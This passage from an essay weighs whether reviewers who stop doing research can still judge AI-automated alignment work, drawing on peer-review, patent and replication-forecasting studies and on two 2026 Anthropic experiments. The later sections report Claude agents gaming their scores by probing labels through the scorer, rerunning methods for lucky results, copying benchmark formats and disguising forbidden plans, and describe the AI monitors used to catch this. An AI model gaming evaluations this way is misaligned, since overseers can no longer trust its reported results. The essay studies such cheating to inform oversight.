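The reviewers' confidence in their assessments had a correlation of 0.25 with the citations of accepted papers, and predicted them better than the reviewers' quality scores did. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clearly written papers made reviewers more confident and were also easier for other researchers to use. Reviewers' confidence would be less helpful for judging AI-written research if agents learned to write even flawed papers clearly.

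### Age, experience and the quality of reviews

The *BMJ* and NeurIPS experiments show how the average reviewer performs. Several medical journals have also tried to find out which reviewers are better, usually by having editors rate each review. Their results come closest to comparing reviewers who still do research with those who have stopped, although none of the studies was designed to make that comparison.

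Callaham and Tercier (2007), in *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers*, surveyed 306 reviewers for *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, whose editors had rated 2,856 of their reviews on a five-point scale. Neither academic rank nor formal training in critical appraisal nor having led a grant-funded research project predicted better reviews. Reviewers who had finished their medical training less than ten years earlier did somewhat better in a simple comparison. After Callaham and Tercier adjusted for other characteristics, the main predictors were where reviewers worked and what else they had judged. Reviewers at university-run hospitals wrote better reviews, those who had assessed grant applications were more likely to write an acceptable review, and members of editorial boards were more likely to write an excellent one.

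This resembles the later gymnastics experiment, in which practice at judging seemed to matter more than being able to perform. The university advantage also fits Collins's theory, since people at a university hospital can talk with active researchers every day. But journals choose good reviewers for their boards, and university hospitals may hire people who are better at this sort of work. Sitting on an ethics committee, which is also a kind of judging, was associated with worse reviews. Together, these characteristics predicted review quality hardly better than chance.

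Callaham and Tercier also summarise four earlier studies. Reviewers under 40 did better in two of them, one by Arthur Evans and colleagues and the other by Nick Black and colleagues at the *BMJ*. In a third, of a radiology journal, ratings fell with age, most sharply at 60. The fourth found that high-ranking reviewers with a reputation as leaders in their field produced the lowest proportion of good reviews and were the most likely to refuse to review.

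Black and colleagues' 1998 study is especially relevant because they recorded whether each reviewer was currently a research investigator. According to Callaham and Tercier, being one made no difference to review quality. Youth and training in epidemiology or statistics did, but together they explained only 2 percent of the variation. Schroter and colleagues, however, treated being a current investigator as a factor known to influence review quality and made sure their three groups were balanced on it.

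If Callaham and Tercier's summary is right, it is weak evidence against the idea that reviewers must keep doing research. The *BMJ* publishes work from all of medicine, so a current investigator may be studying something quite unlike the paper under review. The reviewers who were not investigators could have stopped doing research last year, stopped 20 years ago or never started. The editors also rated the reviews without knowing how many errors each paper contained, so a thorough, courteous review that misses a fatal flaw can earn a high rating if the editor has missed it too.

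### Reviewers who get worse over the years

Michael Callaham and Charles McCulloch followed the same reviewers over time to see whether individuals changed, which comparing young reviewers with old ones cannot show. They analysed 14 years of ratings at *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, covering almost 15,000 reviews by about 1,500 reviewers. Retraction Watch's *Do peer reviewers get worse with experience* (2010) reports that 92 percent of the reviewers got worse and 8 percent improved slightly.

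The decline was slow. The average reviewer would have taken 12.5 years to fall half a point on the five-point scale, a difference that earlier work had found editors cared about. Only 3 percent of those who declined would have fallen that far in under five years. Better-than-average reviewers declined about half as fast as the rest.

These reviewers' ratings fell even though they kept reviewing for years, which is evidence against the hope that reviewing is enough to keep a reviewer skilled. A full-time reviewer would get much more practice than someone who reviews a few papers a year for a journal, but that practice might be no better. Callaham and McCulloch recommended deliberate practice, in which people work on their weaknesses and quickly learn how they did, but acknowledged that reviewers hardly ever get such feedback.

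It is much less clear why the ratings fell. Callaham and McCulloch suggested that reviewers' thinking could slow with age, their training could go out of date, and they might make up their minds too early. Reviewers also take on other duties as they become more senior, and lose interest as the work becomes familiar. In a comment on the Retraction Watch article, Callaham called motivation the key issue. He still reviewed occasionally, but was no longer willing to explain all his concerns in as much detail.

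Other commenters offered an explanation closer to loss of practice. One thought that senior biologists lose touch with laboratory techniques and no longer notice when a method could not have produced the data in a paper, whereas a good postdoctoral researcher or even a PhD student would. Others said that busy professors hand their reviewing to students. Callaham agreed that this happened, and said that reviewers very rarely asked his journal for permission, though they were supposed to. If the practice is common, some of the reviews in these studies came from active young researchers but counted towards a senior researcher's score.

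The data cannot separate these explanations because the changes tend to happen to the same people at the same time. A typical 60-year-old professor has more meetings than a postdoctoral researcher, learned the methods longer ago and spends less time running experiments. The studies recorded age or years since training, but not when each reviewer last did the kind of work under review. Adjusting for age would not solve the problem, because if people usually give up hands-on research as they get older, the adjustment could also remove the effect of lost practice.

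Isolating the effect of stopping research would require comparing reviewers of similar age, with the same amount of time, some of whom had stopped. The automation of alignment research might provide such a group. Many of the people affected are young, and they would stop because an AI agent had taken over the experiments, not because they had become managers or lost interest. If their reviews got worse, age would be an unlikely explanation.

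### Reviewers who work on the same topic

Grant review panels allow another comparison, between reviewers who work close to a topic and those who work further away. The economist Danielle Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, studied panels at the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research. She found that evaluators were both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area. Their knowledge improved decisions slightly more than their bias harmed them, so barring them from evaluating such projects could make decisions worse.

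She judged the panels partly by how many citations the projects later received. A chart based on her results, in the American Economic Association's *Do experts really know better?*, shows that evaluators in closely related fields, who had cited an applicant's work, were better at recognizing promising projects.

Someone who stops doing alignment research probably moves away from the topic gradually and loses some of this knowledge. They might also lose some of the bias, since they no longer have a rival project or a result to protect. Li's finding suggests that, on average, the lost knowledge would hurt their reviews slightly more than the reduced bias would help. But former researchers might not become less biased. People can stay loyal to the approach they became known for long after they stop using it, and without new results of their own they have less reason to change their minds.

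All the evaluators on these panels were established scientists, whatever their field, so Li's comparison is about knowledge of a particular topic. A reviewer who has stopped doing research might also lack general research practice.

### People who judge for a living

Patent examiners evaluate other people's technical work full time, as alignment researchers would in the late stage of the plan. An examiner decides whether an invention is new, largely by searching for earlier patents and publications that describe something similar ("prior art"). Most examiners have a degree in science or engineering, but inventing things is not part of their job.

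In *Examiner Characteristics and Patent Office Outcomes* (2012), Mark Lemley and Bhaven Sampat found that more experienced American patent examiners cited less prior art, granted more patents, and were more likely to grant a patent without first rejecting the application. These examiners may have learned to recognise good applications quickly, or become less careful.

Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman found evidence that time pressure was part of the reason. The patent office gives examiners less time per application when it promotes them. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (2017), they followed individual examiners through a series of promotions. After being promoted, examiners scrutinised applications less and granted more of them, and the additional patents were of below-average quality. Someone who looked only at the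 examiners' years of service might have blamed declining skill for an effect that was partly due to lack of time. An AI lab could easily make the same mistake, because each reviewer would have more papers to check just as the reviewers were giving up their own research.

Amanda Goodall, who studies leadership, has found better results under former practitioners. In *Highly cited leaders and the performance of research universities* (2009), she found that British universities led by more distinguished scholars later did better in the government's assessments of research. With Lawrence Kahn and Andrew Oswald, she reported in *Why do leaders matter?* (2011) that American professional basketball teams won more games under coaches who had been outstanding players, even though the coaches had stopped playing about two decades earlier.

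This suggests that past practice can stay valuable for a long time. It is compatible with the Italian experiment in which coaches and journalists were poor at predicting free throws, because winning games takes other abilities, such as choosing players and planning tactics. A former alignment researcher might likewise remain good at choosing research directions while getting worse at finding errors in a particular experiment. Goodall's results could also arise because successful organisations attract famous leaders more easily, or because players work harder for a coach they grew up admiring. She compared outstanding former practitioners with less distinguished ones, so we can learn little from her results about how either group would have compared with people still playing or doing research.

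Some American states require medical experts in malpractice cases to have recent professional experience. Courts rely on these experts to judge whether a doctor's treatment met the accepted standard. Michigan generally requires them to have spent most of their working time in the year before the disputed treatment on clinical practice or teaching. Federal courts have no equivalent general rule. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a person can qualify as an expert through knowledge, skill, experience, training or education.

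Laws like Michigan's show only that legislators believed recent practice mattered. Legislators also wanted to keep out witnesses who earned their living by testifying and might say whatever the client needed. Michigan accepts full-time teachers as well as practising doctors, so even a fairly strict rule lets someone stay qualified without treating patients.

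## Trials that compare judging research on paper with carrying it out

Journal reviewers, conference committees and patent examiners mostly judge work by reading about it. A researcher who doubts a result can also rerun the code, add a control experiment or try the method on new data. These checks are themselves research and take many of the same skills as producing the result. A reviewer who has lost those skills can still read the paper, so it matters how well they can judge the work by reading alone.

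### What reruns find

SCORE, a project funded by the American defence research agency DARPA to find faster ways of judging research, reran the original authors' code on the original data for 143 social science papers (The New York Times, 2026). About 9 percent of the results came out completely different, and another 14 percent matched only roughly. The economist Abel Brodeur, who runs a similar project, said that such failures can come from mistakes in formatting data or writing programs. A careful reader would probably have missed most of these mistakes, because a paper describes what its authors meant to compute, which may differ from what their program computed.

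Other problems appear only when someone analyses the data differently or collects new data. SCORE gave the data behind each of 100 papers to at least five teams, which chose their own methods. All the teams got roughly the original result in only about 57 percent of cases. Tyner and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, tested 274 claims from 164 papers on new data. They found a statistically significant effect in the original direction for 151 claims (55 percent). The median effect, expressed as a correlation, fell from 0.25 to 0.10. A failed replication doesn't always mean that the original paper contained an error. Tyner and colleagues tested only positive findings, and chance had probably made some of these look stronger than they were. Some real effects may also depend on who takes part.

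### Research ideas before and after the experiments

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, compared experts' opinions of research ideas with what happened when other experts carried the ideas out. The ideas came from an earlier study by the same three researchers, and all proposed new ways of prompting language models. Human experts wrote some of them, and an AI agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, wrote others. Experts who rated the proposals in the earlier study gave the AI's ideas higher scores than the human experts' ideas.

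For the new study, Si and colleagues recruited 43 researchers, who had published an average of about 15 papers each, and randomly assigned an AI's idea to 24 of them and a person's idea to the other 19. The researchers could choose among seven topics, including safety, bias and mathematics, but they could not choose the idea and did not know where it came from. They had up to three months to run the experiments and write a four-page paper, and spent an average of 103 hours. They could change details such as the data set or the baseline (an existing method that serves as a comparison), but not the proposed method. Then 58 expert reviewers, who also did not know the source of the ideas, wrote 181 reviews of the papers and code, spending about 52 minutes on each.

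| Average score out of ten | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores fell significantly more for the AI's ideas than for the human ideas on all four measures. The AI's ideas scored clearly higher on paper but slightly lower after they were carried out, although with only 43 ideas the final difference could be due to chance.

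The early scores also barely predicted which ideas would do well. The correlation between overall scores before and after the experiments was −0.09 for the AI's ideas and 0.16 for the human ones. For effectiveness, the correlations were 0.17 and 0.02, respectively. The samples were too small to rule out a moderate correlation. Reviewers also disagree a good deal about the same finished paper, so no forecast could have matched the later scores very closely.

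Si and colleagues compared reviewers' comments at the two stages. Reviewers of a proposal often assumed that the method would work and rated how exciting it would then be. Reviewers who had the results could see when the method barely beat a simple alternative. They also objected to missing baselines, unsuitable metrics and high computing costs. Reviewers could in principle have noticed these problems in the proposal, but they rarely did. The researchers who carried out the ideas found further problems, including an AI-written proposal with experiments on a data set that did not exist and another that relied on two data sets lacking the information it needed.

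Part of the drop has other causes. In six of the AI projects, the researchers used an automatic evaluation instead of the planned human one, which made the finished study weaker than the proposal. Leaving out these projects did not change the main result. The two groups of reviewers also answered somewhat different questions, because one rated how well a method would probably work and the other rated how well it had worked. The later reviewers spent less than an hour on each project, so they may also have missed errors.

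Late in the plan to automate alignment research, people would act as a funding body and choose between proposals, and these results are discouraging for that role. They are less informative about reviewers who receive finished papers. Si and colleagues also did not compare reviewers who still ran experiments with reviewers who had stopped. But if experts can hardly tell from a proposal which idea will succeed, reviewers who stop doing research have little of this skill to lose. Losing the ability to spend 100 hours testing an idea could matter more.

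### Choosing the better of two methods

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, gave experts a task with a clearer right answer. They showed 25 researchers descriptions of two methods from published papers and asked which had done better on a set of benchmarks. The 45 pairs covered five topics, including alignment. Five researchers with relevant backgrounds judged each pair, taking about nine minutes each. Their majority vote was right 48.9 percent of the time, about the same as guessing. Even the best researcher on each topic, identified after the answers were scored, averaged only 60 percent. Wen and colleagues had chosen difficult pairs. With only 45 of them, the researchers' true accuracy could also be noticeably higher or lower.

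Individual researchers agreed with the majority 75.1 percent of the time, which Wen and colleagues liken to the agreement between conference committees. But each person's own vote counts toward the majority. If five people each tossed a coin, they would split 5–0 in 1/16 of cases, 4–1 in 5/16 and 3–2 in 10/16, so on average 68.75 percent of them would be in the majority. The researchers agreed only slightly more often than that, and their majority judgments were no more accurate than guessing.

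Wen and colleagues also trained a version of GPT-4.1 on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search older papers. It got 64.4 percent of the 45 pairs right, seven pairs more than the experts' majority vote, and 77 percent of the full set of 1,585. Without the training, it did no better than chance. The descriptions therefore contained clues that the experts did not use, and the model learned them from the outcomes without running any experiments. This fits Kahneman and Klein's view that judgement improves with clear feedback. Reviewers could perhaps practise on old pairs too, whether or not they still did research, but Wen and colleagues did not test this.

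### Looking for copied ideas

Experts can also overlook a problem because nobody has asked them to look for it. The experts in Si and colleagues' earlier study had rated the AI's ideas as more novel than the human ones. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) told 13 researchers to assume that 50 AI-written research documents had copied earlier work, and to look for the sources. Gupta and Pruthi had generated 36 of these documents, all new proposals, with Si and colleagues' code. Another four were examples from the earlier study, and ten were papers by a different system, The AI Scientist.

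In 12 cases (24 percent), a researcher identified a source and its authors confirmed that the document had copied or borrowed heavily from their work. In another six, Gupta and Pruthi could not reach the source's authors. One of the 12 confirmed documents, an example from the earlier study, proposed the same method as a 2023 paper in different words, such as "resonance graph" for "weighted adjacency matrix". The experts who first reviewed it had not identified the source.

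Automatic checks did not solve the problem. As with other flaws, copying was much easier to confirm than to find. Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o write deliberately copied proposals and tested whether software could catch them. When given a copied proposal and its source paper, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each recognised the copying about 89 percent of the time. When they had to search for the source themselves, GPT-4o caught 69 percent of cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 51 percent. The commercial plagiarism checker Turnitin caught none of the 36 proposals it was given.

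Being told to assume copying may have made the researchers too suspicious. In four cases, the people whose work had supposedly been copied lowered the similarity score by two or more points on a five-point scale. Gupta and Pruthi also included no human-written proposals, so their figures do not show that AI copies more than people do.

Anyone can follow an instruction to look for copying, so better instructions might make up for some lost skill. Recognising a disguised source also requires knowing the recent literature, but reviewers who no longer do research can keep up with it by reading.

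### Forecasting which findings will replicate

Social scientists have had more success at predicting results from reading. Before several large replication projects announced their results, researchers could read the original papers and the replication plans, then estimate the chance that each finding would replicate. In surveys they stated a probability, and in prediction markets they traded contracts that paid out if the finding replicated. The final market price served as the group's forecast. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) combined four such projects and counted any forecast of at least 50 percent as a prediction that the finding would replicate.

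| Project | Findings | Replicated | Markets correct | Surveys correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility Project: Psychology | 40 | 38% | 70% | 58% |
| Experimental economics | 18 | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| Many Labs 2 (psychology) | 24 | 46% | 75% | 67% |
| Social science in *Nature* and *Science* | 21 | 62% | 86% | 86% |
| All four | 103 | 49% | 73% | 66% |

The most accurate forecasts came from the project on *Nature* and *Science* papers, which Camerer and colleagues published in 2018. The economics forecasts were no more accurate than assuming every finding would replicate. Forecasters were too optimistic overall. Market prices implied that 63 percent of the findings would replicate, but only 49 percent did. Reviewers with the same tendency would accept too many flawed papers.

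Later projects had similar results. In *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science*, Mody and colleagues (2026) checked forecasts from SCORE against 37 replications. Prediction markets were right 73 percent of the time and structured discussion groups 68 percent. In *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) found only suggestive evidence that forecasts tracked the outcomes, and concluded that running a replication is "much more informative" than predicting it.

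Forecasters have done worse when the new study was not a direct repeat. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2025) cites a project in which experts predicted the results of 22 tests of whether established theories applied in a new context. Their surveys and prediction markets were each right 50 percent of the time. A reviewer judging whether an alignment result will hold for a more capable model faces a similar question.

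### Whether researchers with more experience forecast better

Several forecasting studies compared people with different levels of expertise, but none separated active researchers from former ones. The study of Covid preprints compared 98 experienced participants with 88 beginners, who had published less and knew less about statistics. On 29 claims with known outcomes, the beginners classified 69 percent correctly and the experienced group 61 percent, but the difference was not statistically significant. In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, 233 people without a psychology PhD predicted replication correctly 59 percent of the time, or 67 percent when they were also told how strong the original evidence was.

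In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) reported that experts were better than non-experts at predicting how different incentives would affect people's effort. Among the experts, accuracy was unrelated to citations, academic rank or field. In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) analysed forecasts for a much wider range of projects and found academics slightly more accurate than other people. Expertise in the particular field did not help, and more confident forecasters were less accurate.

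In *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?* (Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman, 2017), cancer researchers gave replications of mouse experiments, on average, a 75 percent chance of reaching statistical significance, but none of the five with known results did. Researchers with a higher h-index, a combined measure of publications and citations, made more accurate forecasts. Specialists in the topic did somewhat worse than other experts, and trainees did about as well as experts overall. But because none of the five reached significance, someone who always predicted failure would have scored well without being able to tell good studies from bad ones.

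These comparisons give little support to the idea that doing more research makes people much better at forecasting from a paper. However, citations and rank reflect a whole career, so they could easily group active researchers with highly cited professors who have not run an experiment for years. *Causal impact of content expertise on predictions of biomedical research outcomes* (Franzoni and Stanaj, 2026) describes a randomised trial designed to isolate the effect of knowing the subject, but knowing the subject is also different from continuing to do research.

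Forecasters may also rely on cues that take little practice to use, such as how plausible a claim is. Gordon and colleagues found that the original study's p-value, a measure of statistical evidence that papers normally report, was related to whether the finding replicated.

### Errors that reading cannot reveal

What a reviewer needs in order to find a problem depends on the problem.

| Problem | What it takes to find it |
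|---|---|
| Weak statistical evidence | Reading the paper |
| A method copied from earlier work | Reading the paper and knowing the literature |
| A missing baseline or control | Reading the paper and thinking of what should be there |
| A program that does not do what the paper describes | Inspecting the code, and often running it |
| A result that depends on one choice of analysis | Analysing the data another way |
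| A result that fails under new conditions | Running a new experiment |

A reviewer who only reads a paper cannot catch errors that are not visible in it. If v is the share of serious errors that are visible, r the share of those that the reviewer catches, and e the share of hidden errors that reruns and new experiments reveal, the detection rate is vr + (1 − v)e. In an invented example, 60 percent of serious errors are visible and the reviewer catches half of them. Without reruns, the detection rate is 30 percent, and even a perfect reader could not exceed 60 percent. If reruns reveal 70 percent of the hidden errors, the rate rises to 58 percent with no improvement in reading. Losing the ability to run checks could therefore do more harm than a modest decline in the ability to read a paper critically.

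Rerunning experiments also takes a lot of time. Si and colleagues' researchers spent roughly 100 hours on each idea. Adding 100 hours of experiments to Leike's 12 hours of review would cut the ratio of research time to review time for a conference paper from about 83 to about 9. Peer review looks so much quicker than research partly because reviewers usually don't rerun the experiments.

AI agents can reduce the work of repeating a study. *The future of replications and peer review in the age of AI* (Kelkar, 2026) describes how they have already rerun published economics analyses. A reviewer who no longer does research could ask an agent to repeat an experiment without knowing how to run it. But the reviewer would still have to notice that a control was missing before asking for it, and that ability may be one of the first to fade.

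## Automated alignment experiments and the work left to people

In two experiments that Anthropic published in 2026, AI agents did alignment research from the first idea to the final result, and people judged the value of the results. Those people were working researchers, so the experiments give an early picture of the reviewer's job when reviewers still do research themselves.

### Nine agents and a weak teacher

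In April, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, including Leike, set nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work on weak-to-strong supervision. In this problem, a weak model labels some training data, making many mistakes, and a stronger model has to learn as much as it can from those labels. The weak model stands in for people who supervise an AI more capable than they are.

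In the main task, the models judged which of two chatbot answers was better. Suppose the weak teacher has accuracy w, and the strong model would reach accuracy c if it trained on correct labels. A method that brings the strong model to accuracy s then gets this score:

performance gap recovered = (s − w) / (c − w)

With a teacher at 60 percent, a ceiling of 80 percent and a result of 75 percent, the score would be 15/20, or 0.75.

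Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, with 800 combined hours of work that cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour. They proposed their own ideas, ran the experiments and shared their findings on a forum. Many directions the authors had expected to fail also worked, which fits the earlier trials in which experts were poor at picking the better idea.

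The comparison somewhat overstates the agents' performance. They could submit unlimited solutions to a server that scored them on the test data, and with enough attempts some solutions will score well by luck. Their methods' performance on new tasks is therefore more informative. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the experiment, the best method scored 0.94 at judging answers to maths problems and 0.47 at judging computer code, which was still double the human baseline. The second-best method scored 0.75 on maths but made results worse on code. Wen and colleagues traced this failure to the method's heavy reliance on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much less accurate for code.

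Wen and colleagues also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the model by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The method starts from the strong model's own preferences between answers, and on the production data these were too weak to correct the bad labels. They suspected that making the model choose A or B immediately was the wrong way to ask for its preferences, and that letting it reason first might work better.

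Anthropic described the method in this trial as the agents' most effective, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* repeated the claim. But Wen and colleagues identify it as a method that had scored 0.78 on the chat task, so the trial did not test the one that scored 0.97. Someone who has never trained a model could find this discrepancy by comparing the two accounts, but working out why the method failed probably requires experience training similar models.

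### Cheating that nobody predicted

The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. On maths, one noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually correct, and told the strong model to choose it. On code, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Others trained the same method many times from different random starting points and kept the luckiest result. Some worked out the correct labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose.

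Wen and colleagues had worked hard to prevent this. They had removed the labels from the agents' workspace and balanced correct and incorrect programs at every level of difficulty, so that the agents couldn't infer correctness from difficulty alone. None of them predicted the agents' tricks, and when they tried to block some, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten across hundreds of hours of work.

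Testing the methods on unfamiliar questions did not expose all the cheating either, because some shortcuts for maths and code worked on those questions too. The researchers found and disqualified the hacked entries, and Anthropic concluded that people need to inspect automated researchers' methods as well as their results. A method that never uses the weak teacher has not solved the problem of learning from one, however high its score. Such a hack is easy to confirm once someone notices it, but neither account gives an estimate of how many the researchers missed.

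The experiment supports Leike's claim about relative effort. Wen and colleagues reported that understanding and verifying the agents' solutions took them far less time than proposing those solutions would have, but they gave no hours for either. Most of the methods were simple, and two of the researchers had already worked on the same problem for a week, so they knew what an honest attempt looked like and how hard it was to beat 0.2. Someone who had only read about weak-to-strong supervision might have needed longer, or accepted the most-common-answer trick as a clever discovery.

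The authors do not expect the agents' methods to stay this easy to understand. They already describe one method as alien. It keeps the half of the training examples whose labels best fit the strong model's internal representation of the data, based partly on whether similar examples have the same label. The authors think optimising only for results will eventually produce ideas that people find hard to verify, and they suggest training agents to make their work legible.

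### Ten alignment failures

In August, Chen and colleagues gave a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, a wider range of ten alignment failures to fix, including deception, flattery, leaking private information and obeying disguised harmful requests. Five agents spent up to 48 hours on each failure, trying to raise a small open model's scores on three to five benchmarks. Each method they tried got about 30 minutes of training on one processor. The researchers hid another benchmark from the agents and added three tests of general ability, which were meant to catch methods that made the model safer by making it less capable.

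The top method for each failure beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark in all ten cases. The gains also held on models up to 4.7 times the size of the ones the agents had worked on. But when the agents had only one benchmark to improve, their methods did not generalise.

To compare the agents with people, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, covering seven of the failures. The researchers had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years, and each had published on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea. Chen and colleagues report that the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours. On disguised harmful requests, the best human idea closed 10 percent of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score, while the agents' best method closed 67 percent. On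 flattery, the best human idea closed 12 percent of the gap and the agents' best method closed 26 percent.

The researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing the results, and the scoring made this a serious handicap. A method's score is the geometric mean of the fractions of the gap it closes on three benchmarks (the cube root of their product). A method that closes 40 percent of the gap on all three scores 40 percent, but one that closes 90 percent on two and nothing on the third scores zero. An agent that got a zero could see which benchmark was responsible and try again. On two of the seven failures, every human idea scored zero. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts per failure, so it partly reflects luck. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison between people and agents.

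They then tested whether people could help by choosing the direction. The agents did about equally well in 30 new runs that started from one of the human ideas and in another 30 where they chose for themselves. Giving five agents five different human ideas did not help either. But in the April experiment, the agents made much more progress when people gave each one a different starting direction, even a vague one. People may therefore help by keeping agents from all trying the same thing, but their specific ideas added little in the August experiment. The test does not show that human ideas in general are useless, because the agents could abandon a human idea if something else worked better, and they had all read a survey of earlier research.

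For problems like these, which have a reliable score, research taste in choosing a method seems to matter less than many researchers would expect. If so, losing some of that taste takes away little that a former researcher needs for working with the agents. Taste matters more for problems without a reliable score, and Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to the hard-to-supervise research that worries Bowkis and colleagues.

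They also ran a trial closer to the plan for automating alignment, in which one model helps align a more capable one. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65 percent of the gap on an automated safety audit, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. However, the agent had been trying to raise its score on that same audit, and Chen and colleagues measured only the ten failures.

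### Too many methods to rerun

The agents in the August experiment produced 1,601 methods. Leike allowed 12 hours for reviewing a conference paper. At that rate, one person would need more than nine years of full-time work to review all the methods. Chen and colleagues required a short paper on each method because, they write, there were far too many for a person to inspect by rerunning them. The papers were meant to let a person understand what an agent had tried and why, and follow up the promising methods.

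Each paper had to explain the motivation, cite at least five earlier works, and describe the training data, the objective and the settings. The agent had to finish the paper before seeing any results and could not change it afterwards. This kept agents from inventing a justification for whatever happened to work. An AI monitor compared the paper with the code and rejected the method if the two differed in any important way or the paper left out something needed to repeat the experiment.

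A person who reads only the papers therefore relies on the monitor to have checked the code. After the runs, a second AI check of the agents' full records, including their reasoning, confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601 cases (2.4 percent). In 26 of them, an agent reran the same method hoping for a luckier score. In others, agents copied a benchmark's format into their training data or disguised a forbidden plan. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for the failure it addressed. The true number could be higher, and Chen and colleagues note that these agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

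### What people still did

In both experiments, people chose the problems and defined success, but they inspected only a fraction of the work.

| Human task | April experiment | August experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the problem | Picked a problem with a single numerical score, and models that took under two hours to train | Picked ten failures that researchers could already measure with benchmarks |
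| Build and validate the measures | Built three sets of test data and removed obvious clues to the answers | Read about 25 examples and 25 model responses for each benchmark |
| Rule out shortcuts | Found and disqualified hacked entries | Wrote the rules for the AI monitors and hid one benchmark from the agents |
| Interpret results | Worked out why methods failed on code and in production | Pointed out side effects that the automatic check had allowed |

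Choosing a suitable problem seems to draw on hands-on experience. Wen and colleagues needed a weak model that did better than chance, a strong model that did much better than the weak one, and training runs short enough for hundreds of experiments. Someone who trains models regularly would have a good idea which models to try. A former researcher could find a suitable pair by trial and error, or ask an agent to, but would first have to know that these conditions mattered.

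Validating a benchmark may depend less on recent research practice. In the August experiment, it meant reading raw examples and responses, which mostly takes patience and a clear idea of what the benchmark should measure. With four to six benchmarks for each of ten failures, reading 50 items per benchmark would mean reading 2,000 to 3,000 in total. A careful former researcher could probably do this well, though boredom might be a problem for anyone.

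The authors were active researchers and had designed the test data with cheating in mind, but they still did not predict the agents' cheating in April. They learned what to look for by watching agents work. Someone who supervises agents all day would get plenty of that experience, possibly more than someone who runs experiments by hand. Reviewers who stop doing research might therefore lose little of their ability to spot cheating.

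Interpreting a failure is where I would expect lost practice to matter most, if it matters anywhere.

In the April experiment, the researchers traced one failure to inaccurate guesses about code and another to weak preferences in the production data, and they knew what to try next. Like the airline pilots with faulty instruments, a former researcher might see that a method had failed in production but not know whether the idea was wrong or the trial was badly set up.

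The August experiment required a different kind of interpretation. The automatic check rejected a method only if it clearly damaged one of the three general abilities. Scores for following instructions fell with the reported method for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, but each drop was small enough to be due to chance. If the methods had no real effect, and rises and falls were equally likely and independent, all ten scores would fall about once in 1,024 times. The results were not fully independent, because some of the failures shared a model, but the pattern still strongly suggests a real loss. Chen and colleagues pointed out the pattern and explained that the check could rule out a collapse in ability but not a smaller loss. Spotting such a pattern takes statistical sense, and the Open University students retained their basic knowledge of statistics well.

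Neither experiment compared active researchers with lapsed ones, so these are guesses about which skills would fade. The experiments produced good material for a test, though. A lab could mix entries in which researchers found cheating with honest ones, hide the verdicts, and count how many of the dishonest entries active and lapsed researchers each identified. The participants would have to be researchers who had not read about the tricks.

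### From producing ideas to designing evaluations

Wen and colleagues think the main bottleneck in alignment research is shifting from proposing and carrying out ideas to designing evaluations, by which they mean finding measures on which agents can improve without merely exploiting quirks of the data. Anthropic drew a similar conclusion and suggested that agents could make up for a lack of research taste by trying very many ideas.

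Leike's original argument compared writing a paper with reading it afterwards. Designing a benchmark is a different kind of evaluation, because it happens before the agents start and is itself research. It can still save a great deal of time, since people can reuse the benchmark. If building and validating the benchmarks took 1,000 hours (an invented figure), that would be less than 40 minutes for each of the 1,601 methods. But a flaw in a benchmark could mislead people about every method the agents tested on it.

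If people keep designing evaluations, they will still be doing some research. They would stay in practice at deciding what to measure and recognising misleading scores, which are probably among a reviewer's most useful skills. They would get less practice at training models and finding out why a run failed. It is uncertain whether they could design good evaluations for long without that experience, since today's designers learned what can go wrong partly by running experiments.

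People may not keep doing this work either. Chen and colleagues propose a tool that would automatically build a realistic test for a newly discovered failure from a few examples. People would still have to find the failure, or recognise it when an agent found it. New and rare failures have no benchmarks, and some may appear only when a model has worked on its own for days. Researchers could find them by reading transcripts, but by January 2026 Claude was already doing most of that reading for Leike's team.

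### Outside experts and a safety argument

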